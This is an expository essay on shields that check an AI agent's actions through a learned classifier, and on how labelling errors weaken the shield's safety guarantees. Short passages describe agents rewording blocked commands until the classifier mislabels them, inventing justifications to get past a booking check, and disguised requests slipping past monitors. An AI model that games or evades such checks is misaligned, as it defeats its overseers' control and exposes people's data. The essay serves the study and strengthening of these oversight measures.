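# Learned classifiers as abstraction functions for shields, and what the shield still guarantees

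## Shields, abstraction functions and where a classifier enters

A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and either passes it to the environment or blocks it. Engineers write a formal rule and a model of what the environment can do, and an algorithm computes from them which actions can never lead to a breach of the rule. The result comes with a mathematical proof that assumes nothing about the agent, which may be a neural network whose workings are not understood.

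However, the algorithm needs a small, finite set of symbols, so each real action, such as an e-mail or a line of shell code, must be translated into one of them. This step was nearly trivial in the early applications. It is often harder for agents that act by writing text, and a trained classifier is the obvious candidate for the job. But classifiers make mistakes, and the proof does not cover them. Researchers have taken different positions on how much of the guarantee then remains.

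### From a rule to a set of permitted actions

The first shields were for hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) considers a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road, and assumes the controller is too complex to verify. The shield must still guarantee three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a phase in which both are red. The shield can check the first two from the current input and output. The third also depends on what the lights showed one step earlier, so the shield uses an automaton to keep track. An automaton is a finite set of states, with a rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. This one needs three states (highway green, farm road green, both red), plus an error state that every forbidden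 step leads to. Rules that can be checked this way are called safety rules, which means that any violation happens at a definite step and nothing later can repair it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, and adds a second automaton for the environment. One example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The computed shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, and an inflow of 2 litres per second with no outflow would bring the level to 100.

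The algorithm finds such dead ends by solving a game. One player, the environment, picks the next observation, and the other picks the action; the positions are pairs of a rule state and an environment state. Starting from the error positions, the algorithm works backwards and marks every position from which the environment can force play into the marked set. Whatever remains unmarked at the end is the winning region, W. In position g, after observation l, the shield permits the set

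{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W },

where δ(g, l, a) is the position that follows action a. It can hand this set to the agent in advance or check the agent's choice afterwards. With free text the second arrangement is the natural one, since nobody can list every possible command beforehand.

When assuming a worst-case environment would make almost everything unsafe, designers use probabilities instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of a breach if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk stays below a threshold. Because this definition assumes safe behaviour after each action, it can underestimate the risk of a whole run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives a four-step example in which a risky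 action has a 0.1 chance of disaster at each step and the run as a whole has a limit of 0.1. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because the agent could play safe afterwards. An agent that takes it every time meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both hold the risk of every run below such a limit and avoid interfering with any safe agent. So even with perfect symbols, limiting the risk at each step does not guarantee the same limit for the whole run.

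### The office agent

Suppose an AI agent works in an office with access to files, e-mail and a shell. Once it has read confidential data, it must not send anything outside the company. Five symbols are enough to express this rule: *read_confidential*, *read_public*, *send_internal*, *send_external* and *other*.

The automaton has three states, *clean*, *tainted* and *violated*, and each run starts in *clean*. From *clean*, the symbol *read_confidential* leads to *tainted*, and the other four symbols leave the state unchanged. From *tainted*, *send_external* leads to *violated*, and the other four leave the state unchanged. A run cannot return from *tainted* to *clean*, because the data stay in the agent's working context, and it cannot leave *violated*. The shield therefore permits all five symbols in *clean* and all but *send_external* in *tainted*. When the shield blocks an action, the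 action does not run and the automaton's state does not change.

The game is easy here because *other* is always available and always harmless. A second rule requiring the agent to send a client a status report before the end of the run would make it harder. Reading a confidential file first would then make the report impossible, so the shield would have to block the reading until the agent has sent the report.

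### The map from actions to symbols

A is the set of concrete actions and Σ is the set of five symbols. The *true map* h : A → Σ gives each action the symbol it should receive under the rule's intended meaning. In general nobody has h as a program, so the classifier's map ĥ : A → Σ is used instead, and the shield works only on ĥ(a). Both maps are abstraction functions in the usual sense.

Every formal treatment of shields has a place for an abstraction function. Alshiekh and colleagues use an observer function that maps states to labels. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes a short Python function that turns an observation into a state of the model, in the simplest case by copying the agent's coordinates. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses a fixed deterministic function that maps the whole history of tool calls and replies to a trace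 of action records. A classifier can serve as the abstraction function without any change to the rest of the setup, which is convenient but slightly risky.

An abstraction is *sound* if its model allows for everything the concrete action can do. Whenever an action a moves the office from one situation to another, the model must contain a matching arrow under h(a). This can fail even without a classifier. Suppose a single shell line reads the payroll file and posts it to an outside server. In *clean*, the shield permits the line whether it is labelled *read_confidential* or *send_external*, and the breach is complete while the automaton is still in a safe state. None of the five symbols fits that line, so either the system must split such commands into parts before labelling them, or the vocabulary needs a sixth symbol. From here on, we assume that each of the office agent's actions has exactly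 one true symbol.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) call a shield "sound" if every agent that keeps to it satisfies the rule with the required probability. They prove that a shield computed on a finite abstraction is also sound for the concrete environment, even if that environment has infinitely many states. In this theorem, the abstraction map is a fixed, exact function, with no term for error.

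### What the perfect-label shield proves

Call the shield as synthesized, on the assumption that every symbol is correct, the *perfect-label shield*. For the office agent its guarantee rests on four conditions:

- ĥ(a) = h(a) for every action a in the run
- the abstraction is sound
- no action reaches the environment except through the shield
- the run starts in the winning region

Under these conditions, the true symbols of the actions the agent carries out never lead the automaton to *violated*, and the shield always allows at least one symbol. Both guarantees hold with certainty for runs of any length, even if the agent is actively hostile.

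In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use for their proof, the shield's side wins any play in which the environment departs from its model. The proof therefore shows only that the rule's error state cannot be reached until the model's own error state has been reached, which means the abstraction was wrong. Könighofer and colleagues likewise write that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". They add that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

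If we replace h with ĥ and drop the first condition, the proof still shows that the *labels* ĥ(a₁), ĥ(a₂), … obey the rule. It shows nothing about the actions themselves without some further fact connecting ĥ with h. Errors are also harder to notice than in the water tank example. If the tank fills faster than the model allows, the model automaton enters its error state and the engineers can find out, whereas if the classifier labels an outside e-mail *send_internal*, the log contains a legal string of symbols and no sign of the error.

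### Why use a classifier at all

Many symbols need no classifier. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) builds shields over numerical data, where a symbol stands for a condition such as x < 10 and a solver evaluates it exactly. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), the runtime parses the model's text into tool calls, so ordinary code can check a rule about which tool may follow which. In the office example, the recipient's address separates *send_internal* from *send_external* as long as the agent uses the mail tool. But whether an unmarked spreadsheet is confidential depends on its contents, and a shell command that starts a script may not show what the script does. In such cases, a person or a classifier has to judge. In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a language model called the labeller turns the task description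 and the tools' natural-language replies into formal events, and deterministic code checks each tool call against a game computed from a company manual. The code relies on those events, so a labelling error can make its check wrong.

### Misses and false alarms

A *miss* is a labelling error that makes the shield permit an action it would have blocked given the true symbol. A *false alarm* is one that makes it block an action it would have permitted. In both cases, the error may have been made on an earlier action, because a wrong label can leave the automaton in the wrong state.

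| State | True symbol | Classifier's symbol | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *tainted* | *send_external* | *send_internal* | The shield permits the e-mail: a miss |
| *clean* | *read_confidential* | *read_public* | The automaton stays in *clean*, and the shield permits a later outside e-mail: a miss with delay |
| *tainted* | *send_internal* | *send_external* | The shield blocks a harmless e-mail: a false alarm |
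| *clean* | *read_public* | *read_confidential* | The automaton moves to *tainted*, and the shield blocks a later legitimate e-mail: a false alarm with delay |
| either | *read_public* | *other* | None |

The second row is the difficult case because every label after the error may be correct, including the label of the e-mail that does the damage. The chance of at least one such error also grows with the length of the run.

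There are twenty ways to mistake one of the five symbols for another. Six of these, the confusions among *read_public*, *send_internal* and *other*, have no effect because the automaton treats the three alike. Eight can produce a miss: those in which the true symbol is *read_confidential* or *send_external*. Eight can produce a false alarm. Two confusions are counted in both groups, because mistaking a confidential read for an outside e-mail, or the reverse, can cause either a miss or a false alarm depending on the state. A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time may make all its mistakes on the confidential files, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to the *miss rate*, the share of actions that should be blocked but that the shield permits because of a labelling error.

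### Labelling the world and labelling the action

Most of the theory on shields with fallible labels deals with uncertainty about the state rather than the action. One example in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the runway's centre line as it taxis. The true state s is hidden, and a neural network turns the camera image into a discrete reading o with probability Z(o | s). The paper starts from a shield that assigns a set of permitted actions to each true state, then adapts it to the case where only the readings are available. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also begins with a perception function from observations to states. In both papers, the proposed action is known exactly. For the office agent, the action itself is uncertain, and the automaton's state is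 uncertain only because it depends on earlier actions.

Much carries over, including the hidden true symbol and the noisy reading of it. One can write the classifier's behaviour as a five-by-five table of probabilities Z(label | true symbol). The dangerous entries are in the rows for *read_confidential* and *send_external*.

The independence of that table from the agent does not carry over. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a new control policy changes which states the aircraft visits but not Z(o | s), because a given position on the runway produces the same spread of images whichever policy is steering. An office agent, however, writes the text that the classifier labels. If retraining moves it from the mail tool to scripts it writes itself, the row for *send_external* changes even though the symbol stays the same. Agents can also supply misleading grounds for a label. In the travel-booking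 task of Anand and colleagues, agents often invented an urgent reason for booking business class and then tried to book it.

The agent may also see the verdict. After a blocked call, MENTOR replies with advice on what to do instead, which helps an honest agent finish its task. But an agent that gets such replies can also reword the command and try again. Even without intending to deceive, an agent that keeps whatever wording goes through will drift towards wordings that the classifier gets wrong.

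## How labelling errors add up over a run

An office agent may propose hundreds of actions in one run, and the classifier has to label all of them. Its accuracy on single actions is of little use without an estimate of the chance that a whole run goes well. There are two short ways to calculate this chance, but they need different evidence, and it is easy to use one with the evidence for the other.

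### Up to the first miss

We can analyse labelling errors by comparing two copies of the automaton running side by side. The shield's copy receives the classifier's labels, while the true copy receives the true symbols of the actions the agent carries out. The comparison is theoretical, because nobody can build the true copy. The first miss is the first step at which the shield permits an action that the perfect-label shield, working from the true copy's state, would have blocked.

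Up to that step, the perfect-label shield would have permitted everything the agent did, so its proof covers the run so far and the true copy has not reached *violated*. A run that does reach *violated* by step H must therefore contain a miss at or before step H. (H is the horizon, the number of steps that the guarantee has to cover.) Hence

P(violation by step H) ≤ P(miss by step H).

False alarms do not appear in this formula because they only remove actions, and an agent with fewer actions still obeys the shield. This requires a harmless alternative, such as *other* in the office. The water tank has none, because the valve is always either open or shut, so a false alarm that blocks the only safe setting is as bad as a miss.

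If the perfect-label shield itself accepts some risk, the right-hand side needs a second term. Let r be the highest probability of a violation within H steps for any agent that keeps to the perfect-label shield. Now imagine an altered run in which the shield switches to perfect labels at the moment of the first miss. The altered run and the real one are identical until then. A violation in the real run either comes with or after a miss, or it also happens in the altered run, where its probability is at most r. So

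P(violation by step H) ≤ P(miss by step H) + r.

The value of r has to hold for every agent, because false alarms change what the agent does next and may lead it to behave in ways nobody tested. For the office rule, r is zero.

### Adding or multiplying

A miss requires a labelling error at the same step or earlier, and for the office agent it must be an error on a confidential read or an outside e-mail. Let eₜ be the probability that the classifier makes such a harmful error at step t. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

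P(miss by step H) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H.

The probability that a run contains at least one harmful labelling error is at most the sum of the probabilities of a harmful error at each step. This union bound holds however the errors depend on one another. The sum is also the expected number of harmful errors per run, which engineers can estimate by having people check the labels in complete runs.

Those runs must come from the closed loop, with agent, classifier, shield and environment acting on one another, because eₜ depends on what the agent proposes. If 5 per cent of proposals are confidential reads or outside e-mails, and the classifier mislabels 2 per cent of those, the error rate is 0.001 per step. An agent that proposes twice as many has an error rate of 0.002 with the same classifier. H also has to count proposals rather than completed actions, so an agent that rewords a blocked command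 nine times has used ten steps.

The second version multiplies. Suppose that at every step, *given that no harmful error has happened so far*, the chance of one is at most e. Then the chance of getting through H steps without any is at least (1 − e)ᴴ, and

P(miss by step H) ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ.

| Error rate e | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
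| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

For 100 steps, the summed bound is 100 per cent at e = 0.01 and 10 per cent at e = 0.001. The multiplied bound is always at least as tight, but it requires the error rate at each step given no earlier errors, and the average error rate cannot replace that.

Suppose the agent runs exactly one script in every run of 100 steps, at a random moment, and the classifier always mislabels it. The error rate is 1 per cent at each step, yet every run contains an error, whereas the formula gives at most 63 per cent. The chance of an error at the next step, given none so far, rises during the run and reaches 100 per cent after 99 clean steps, because the script must come last. Suppose instead that one run in a hundred consists entirely of a file type that the classifier always mislabels, and the other 99 have no errors. The rate is again 1 per cent at each step, but only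 1 per cent of runs contain an error. So with a per-step error rate of 1 per cent, anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent of runs can contain an error.

An agent that rewords blocked commands is closer to the script case. Each blocked attempt is part of a history with no labelling errors, because the classifier labelled it correctly, and the reworded command that follows can be more dangerous than an average proposal.

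### Runs without an end

For any constant e above zero, the bound 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ approaches 1 as H grows and stops being useful. It passes 50 per cent after 69 steps at e = 0.01 and after 693 steps at e = 0.001. Keeping it at 1 per cent requires an error rate of about 0.0001 for 100 steps and about 0.00001 for 1,000 steps.

With perfect labels, the shield's guarantee held for runs of any length, but a classifier with a fixed error rate cannot support such a guarantee. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* considers only finite horizons for a related reason. For many agents, including the paper's taxiing aircraft, the probability of a violation in an endless run is often one.

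A bound of 1 gives no information about whether a violation will occur. For the bound to be informative over an endless run, the sum e₁ + e₂ + … has to stay finite, so the error rate has to fall as the run goes on. One way to arrange this is to label each file once and store the label. In an office with 500 files, the classifier then has 500 chances to misjudge a file, however long the agent works, though a wrong label stays wrong. Storing labels doesn't help with new e-mails and scripts, because each one needs a new label.

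Cutting the work into short runs helps less than it seems to, because errors still add up across runs. At e = 0.001, a company that does 100 runs a day, each with 100 steps, should expect ten harmful errors a day.

### One missed read

The bounds count runs with at least one violation. They do not count violations, and here the automaton's memory makes a large difference.

| Step | Action | Label | True state | Shield's state |
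|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the payroll file | *read_public* | *tainted* | *clean* |
| 2 | e-mails a colleague | *send_internal* | *tainted* | *clean* |
| 3 | e-mails a supplier | *send_external* | *violated* | *clean* |
| 4 | reads an employment contract | *read_confidential* | *violated* | *tainted* |
| 5 | tries to e-mail the supplier again | *send_external* | *violated* | *tainted*, and the shield blocks the e-mail |

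The only error is the missed read at step 1, but it makes the shield permit every outside e-mail until step 4, even those labelled correctly. If the agent sends eight outside e-mails in that time, the missed read causes eight leaks. A wrong label on an outside e-mail lets only that e-mail through, because the next one gets a new label.

Step 4 corrects the shield's state by luck. Suppose the classifier misses each confidential file independently with probability 0.02. If an agent reads three such files before its first outside e-mail, the probability that the classifier misses all three, leaving the automaton in the wrong state, is 0.02³, or eight in a million. But three spreadsheets from the same folder are probably similar, so if the classifier misses one it may also miss the others, and the probability may be close to 0.02.

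False alarms also persist for the rest of the run, because nothing corrects them. If the classifier has an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking a public file for a confidential one at each read, 63 per cent of runs with 100 public reads end up wrongly marked *tainted*.

The same problem arises with reward machines, which are automata that track a learning agent's progress through a task and determine when it earns a reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. If the detector misses the coffee machine, the automaton stays in its first state, and the agent gets no reward when it reaches the office. The paper's system keeps a probability for every automaton state instead of committing to one. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain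 Environments* (2024) argues that such noise is unavoidable in practice, since even whether a pedestrian is crossing must be judged from imperfect or obstructed sensors.

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) tested agents that rely on a faulty detector. The agent digs for gold on a small grid, and the detector estimates which squares hold some. Rounding each estimate to yes or no worked well while the errors were small, but failed whenever an error pushed an estimate across the threshold. With another simple method, the agent usually exploited the detector's errors by digging in the same square repeatedly. Treating every dig as an independent chance encourages this. If the detector gives a square a 30 per cent chance of gold, ten digs seem to give a 97 per cent chance of having found some, although the square either holds gold or does not. A method that accounted for the dependence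 over time was much more robust. Multiplying error rates for repeated looks at one file is the same mistake, because it treats the looks as independent.

A labelling error can also hide an event. If the classifier labels a confidential read *other*, the automaton behaves as if the read had never happened. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) studies monitors that lose events. Treating the incomplete record as complete leads to missed violations and false alarms. The paper constructs monitors that limit these errors, but they depend on a model of which events can go missing. It is unclear where such a model would come from for text that an agent writes itself.

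### Which errors are on the safe side

One remedy is to label a file confidential whenever the classifier is uncertain. This works for the rule against leaks, because labelling a *read_public* event as *read_confidential* can cause false alarms but no misses.

Now take a rule that the agent may pay an invoice only after a manager has approved it. The symbol *approval_given* moves the automaton to a state in which the shield permits the payment. Over-reporting this symbol is the dangerous error. If the classifier labels "looks fine, will check tomorrow" as an approval, the shield lets the agent pay before the manager has approved the invoice. The cautious policy is to report the symbol only when the evidence is overwhelming.

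For any finite automaton, a program can check which errors are safe. Call the label y a *cautious stand-in* for the true symbol x if two things hold in every state:

- whenever the shield permits y, it would also permit x
- after y, the automaton permits no future sequence of symbols that it would have forbidden after x

If the classifier's errors only replace symbols with cautious stand-ins, the shield's automaton is never more lenient than the true one. This follows by induction, because it holds at the start of the run and the two conditions preserve it at every step.

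In the office example, *read_confidential* is a cautious label for an action that is really *read_public*, *send_internal* or *other*. It is not cautious for *send_external*, because the shield permits reads in the *tainted* state, so an external e-mail labelled as a read would be sent. Labelling a *read_confidential* action as *send_external* is not cautious either, because the automaton stays in *clean* when it should move to *tainted*. If a shell command could be either action, no single label is cautious, and the shield would need to receive both labels.

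Adding a second rule can make a harmless labelling error harmful. Add the earlier rule that the client must get a status report, and suppose that the automaton takes the first *send_external* to be the report. Under the rule against leaks alone, labelling an internal e-mail *send_external* was harmless. Now the automaton treats the report as sent, so the shield lets the agent read confidential files. The shield then blocks every outside e-mail, and the client never gets the report. The opposite error, labelling an outside e-mail *send_internal*, can still cause leaks. Cautious labelling therefore only works when errors in one direction are harmless under every rule, which is no longer true of *send_external*.

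*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) describes caution in logical terms. A monitor should act when some condition held in the original sequence of events, but it receives a corrupted copy. The framework replaces the condition with one that the monitor can check on the copy and that still implies the original. The aim is to find the weakest such substitute, so that the monitor misses as few occasions to act as possible. The monitor still acts less often, and sometimes fails to act when it should. In a shield, this caution produces false alarms if acting means letting an e-mail through, and misses if acting means stopping one.

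### Shields that accept some risk

The perfect-label shield's own risk, r, can be above zero when the shield is probabilistic and permits every action whose risk stays below a threshold λ. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* proves what such a threshold is worth over a whole run. The theorem assumes perfect perception, a safe starting state and a run that never gets stuck, which means that it never reaches a state where the shield permits no action at all. Then, for any agent that keeps to the shield,

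P(violation within H steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)ᴴ.

The formula has the same structure as the one for labels and follows from a similar argument. A permitted action leads directly into an unsafe state with probability at most λ, since otherwise no later behaviour could keep the risk down to λ. So the agent avoids the unsafe states on that step with probability at least 1 − λ. Because the run never gets stuck, the shield permits at least one action in the state the agent reaches, and the same limit applies to that action.

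The four-step example of Könighofer and colleagues has a risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, which equals this bound, so no tighter bound holds in general. A longer lookahead does not improve the general bound, because a safe option is always available later in that example. The risky action therefore passes the shield's test whether the shield looks five or fifty steps ahead.

These are weak promises unless λ is tiny. At λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in the paper's taxiing experiments, the formula gives 96 per cent for 30 steps, the longest run there. (The theorem would not apply to those experiments anyway, because their perception is imperfect.)

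The condition about getting stuck is important because a fixed threshold, which gives a bound for the whole run, sometimes leaves no action to permit. Earlier probabilistic shields compared each action with the safest one available, so they always permitted something. But they gave no bound for the run, because even the safest action might be terrible. The paper gives an example where an agent that follows the shield is almost certain to get stuck, so there is no general limit on that probability. For an office agent, stopping and calling a person may be good enough.

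If the chance of a labelling error at each step, given none so far, is at most e, and each permitted action has a risk of at most λ, the chance of getting safely through a step is at least (1 − e)(1 − λ). With both at 0.001, the chance of failure over 100 steps is at most about 18 per cent. The paper leaves a run-level theorem for imperfect perception to future work. The obstacle seems to be the lack of a value of e that holds in the closed loop.

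Limiting the risk of the run directly would be more natural, but the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues stands in the way. Their counterexample can be pictured as two rooms, each with a safe button and a fatal one. A fair coin decides which room the agent enters, and the run may end badly with probability at most 0.5. An agent that presses the fatal button in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that presses it in both is not. When an agent tries to press the fatal button in room 1, the shield has no evidence of what the agent would have done in room 2. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with an agent that was within the limit. If it permits the action, it must block the fatal button in room 2, which interferes with an agent that presses it only there.

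Such a case exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0 the conflict disappears, and classical shields are both safe and minimally intrusive. In between, designers have to choose:

- An *optimistic* shield assumes the best about the paths that the run did not take. It never interferes with an acceptable agent, but some unacceptable ones get through.
- A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about those paths. It holds the limit for every agent, but in the paper's experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield.
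- A *saturated* shield holds the limit and could not allow any further agent without breaking it. Many such shields exist for the same problem. In the example, one of them allows the fatal button in room 1 and another allows it in room 2.

The rule "never leak" limits the chance of a leak to 0. If a company accepts a 1 per cent chance of a leak per run because its classifier is imperfect, the rule is no longer absolute. A shield that used this 1 per cent to let through e-mails with slightly doubtful labels would probably run into the two-room problem, since the right decision on one e-mail depends on what the agent would have done in runs that never happened.

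### Several layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent needs three checks because the relevant facts arrive at different times. A user layer compares the plan with instructions and policy before the agent has observed anything. An operational layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the system has a certificate for the present situation. During execution, a functional layer keeps speeds, forces and distances within limits. Each layer has a contract under which its guarantee holds with a stated probability if its assumption holds. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

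The paper's example is a care-home robot that visits residents and brings them water. Its three guarantees hold with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which are illustrative, not measured. The robot is safe only if all three hold. The guarantees fail with probabilities 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. In the worst case the failures never overlap, so their probabilities add up to 0.23 and the robot is safe with probability at least 0.77. This is the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound, which is the union bound applied to layers instead of steps.

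The chain rule uses more information, multiplying 0.95 by the probability that the operational layer's guarantee holds given that the user layer's did, and then by the probability that the functional layer's holds given both. If these conditional probabilities are 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 0.857. The chain rule is exact and doesn't assume independence, but it requires estimates of the conditional probabilities. Multiplying the three original figures as if the layers were independent gives 0.787.

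One weak layer keeps the Fréchet–Bonferroni floor low even when the other layers are strong. If the operational layer drops to 0.75, the floor drops to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 brings it up to only 0.73. A shield like the office agent's would belong to the user layer. With e = 0.001 and runs of 100 steps, it would contribute about 0.905 instead of 0.95, which would give a floor of about 0.725 with the operational layer at its original value.

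However, the layers' errors may be correlated. Several layers may use the same language model, and one bad input can then make them all fail. Using different models helps only partly, as Bensalem and colleagues concede, because these models share much of their training data and all the layers process the same plan.

When every layer has to hold, overlapping failures raise the overall success rate, because the same number of failures spoils fewer runs. The chain-rule figure already depends on this. In it, the operational layer succeeds more often when the user layer has succeeded (0.94 instead of 0.90), which is possible only if the two tend to fail together. The paper's numbers imply that both fail in 4.3 per cent of runs, against 0.5 per cent if they were independent. Its appendix contradicts this by assuming an overlap of 2 per cent for each pair of layers, and gets 0.826 from another exact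 formula. The appendix also gives 0.830 as a lower bound based on the pairwise overlaps, but this is higher than its own exact value. The formula gives an upper bound, so it should not be used to certify a system.

Correlated errors do harm when layers back each other up. Suppose two classifiers label each e-mail, the shield treats it as external if either of them does, and each misses 2 per cent of outside e-mails. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.04 per cent of outside e-mails. Without independence, the two rates guarantee only that the pair misses at most 2 per cent, because the second classifier may miss exactly the same e-mails as the first. By the chain rule, the pair's miss rate is the first classifier's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the e-mails the first one missed, so the latter rate is the one to measure. If it is one half, the pair misses 1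 per cent, which is 25 times the figure under independence.

An adversary is a likely shared cause of such failures, because a disguised request that gets past one classifier may well get past its backup. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which leading language models, without a dedicated monitor, missed 12 per cent of requests outside their assigned domain. When the testers disguised the requests, the figure rose to 71 per cent.

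## First position: state the guarantee relative to the labels

The simplest way to deal with labelling errors is to leave them out of the proof. On this view, the theorem should cover only what the shield does with the symbols it receives. The developer measures the classifier's accuracy and publishes it separately. The guarantee is then that a run obeys the rule if its labels are correct.

Stating the guarantee relative to the labels may be better than giving a language model the whole log and asking whether the agent broke the rule. The model would have to recognise single events and also keep track of what follows from them hundreds of steps later. Language models are fairly good at the first task but unreliable at the second, which an automaton does without error. The guarantee can still look evasive, since the company cares about leaked files and not about symbols.

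### Tracking a rule by rewriting it

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, built a system called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance) that divides the work this way. At each step a *labeller*, which can be a language model, reads the log so far and returns the set of propositions that hold. A proposition is like a symbol, except that several can hold at once. A program then checks these sets against a rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The formula □p means that p holds now and at every later step.

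With c for a confidential read and e for an outside e-mail, the office rule is

□(c → □¬e).

TRAC does not turn this formula into an automaton. After each step it rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy, a technique called *progression*. For formulas that begin with □, the rewriting follows

prg(□φ, σ) = prg(φ, σ) ∧ □φ,

where σ is the set of propositions the labeller has just returned. A single proposition becomes True if it is in σ and False if it is not.

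A public read leaves the office rule unchanged, because c is false and the part in brackets becomes True. A confidential read turns the part in brackets into □¬e, and the whole formula simplifies to □¬e. If an outside e-mail follows, □¬e becomes False and TRAC reports a violation. The three formulas correspond to the automaton's states *clean*, *tainted* and *violated*. With progression, developers can add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything. The remaining formula is readable enough to put into the agent's prompt as a warning.

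TRAC's soundness theorem assumes a labeller that never returns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one. Under this assumption, if TRAC reports "violated", no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule, and if it reports "satisfied", no continuation can break it. Its third verdict means that the rule has been neither violated nor satisfied yet.

This theorem rules out false alarms but not misses, so even a monitor that always returned "neither yet" would satisfy it. A shield needs the converse, that no violation goes unreported. Progression does not always provide this, because a formula can become impossible to satisfy before the rewriting reduces it to False. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the gap and cite an argument that such cases are rare in practice, and the office rule is not one of these cases.

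A wrong label can also make the formula permanently False, so one variant of TRAC restores the original formula after every verdict. This works well for counting violations in a log, but it would be a mistake for the office agent. After the first leak, the formula would return to its *clean* form while the payroll data were still in the agent's context, so the next outside e-mail would pass.

### Labellers against judges

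To test the division of labour, Alamdari and colleagues collected logs from several language-model agents in three text environments. In the first, a truck delivers twenty packages under rules such as "package 3 before package 2". In the second, the agent cooks a meal and must examine each item right after taking it. In the third, the agent does simple science tasks and, after opening a door, must go through it at the next step. Models either judged whole logs or labelled single steps for TRAC. The researchers scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of reported verdicts that are correct with the share of correct verdicts that the method reports.

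TRAC with a language model as labeller scored highest in all three environments, and even small labellers did better than the largest judges. Giving some judges the true propositions for every step, and telling them to trust these, did not reliably improve their scores. These judges had little need to recognise the events themselves, so their difficulty must have been in tracking them.

The size of the gap is less certain, because the reference verdicts came from TRAC itself, running on perfect labels extracted by ordinary code. TRAC therefore follows the test's conventions, such as when to restart after a violation, by construction, while a judge has to infer them from its prompt.

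A second set of tests avoided this problem, because the judge only had to decide whether a complete log satisfied a rule. The logs were random sentences about animals, coloured shapes and numbers. The simplest rule required event A to occur and event B to follow at some later point. The tests placed the two events between 1 and 1,000 steps apart. Smaller models began to fail at about ten steps and fell nearly to chance. The largest models stayed accurate on this rule but did worse on a nested one with sixteen possible paths. Accuracy also fell when the number of rules rose from 1 to 20 and when each step described more objects. Wording the rule more precisely or adding its formula did not reliably help.

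The listed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models would probably handle longer distances. The listed models also had no tools. A model that could write a short program to check the log would do better, but it would then separate labelling from tracking, as TRAC does.

### Probabilities that depend on the same condition

Some systems replace the yes-or-no verdict with a probability, but this does not necessarily account for labelling errors. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to stay safe from its current state onwards. Experts first choose a set of *predicates*, which are yes-or-no conditions on the situation. Examples for a household robot are "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". The answers together form a symbolic state, and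 each recorded run becomes a sequence of such states.

ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from these sequences, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. It estimates these chances essentially by counting. If the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those, the estimated probability is 31/184, or about 17 per cent. ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every possible transition so that transitions missing from the data do not get probability zero. Software then calculates the chance of never reaching an unsafe state. If this chance is below a threshold, ProbGuard warns the agent or stops it.

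The accompanying guarantee is of a kind called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Let p be the true chain's probability of staying safe and p̂ the learned chain's. The guarantee is

P(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

so with confidence 1 − δ the estimate is off by at most ε. This covers errors that arise because the transition probabilities come from a limited number of runs. It does not cover errors in the predicates. The definition simply assumes that each predicate returns the right answer, and Wang and colleagues note that the bound does not extend to an inadequate abstraction.

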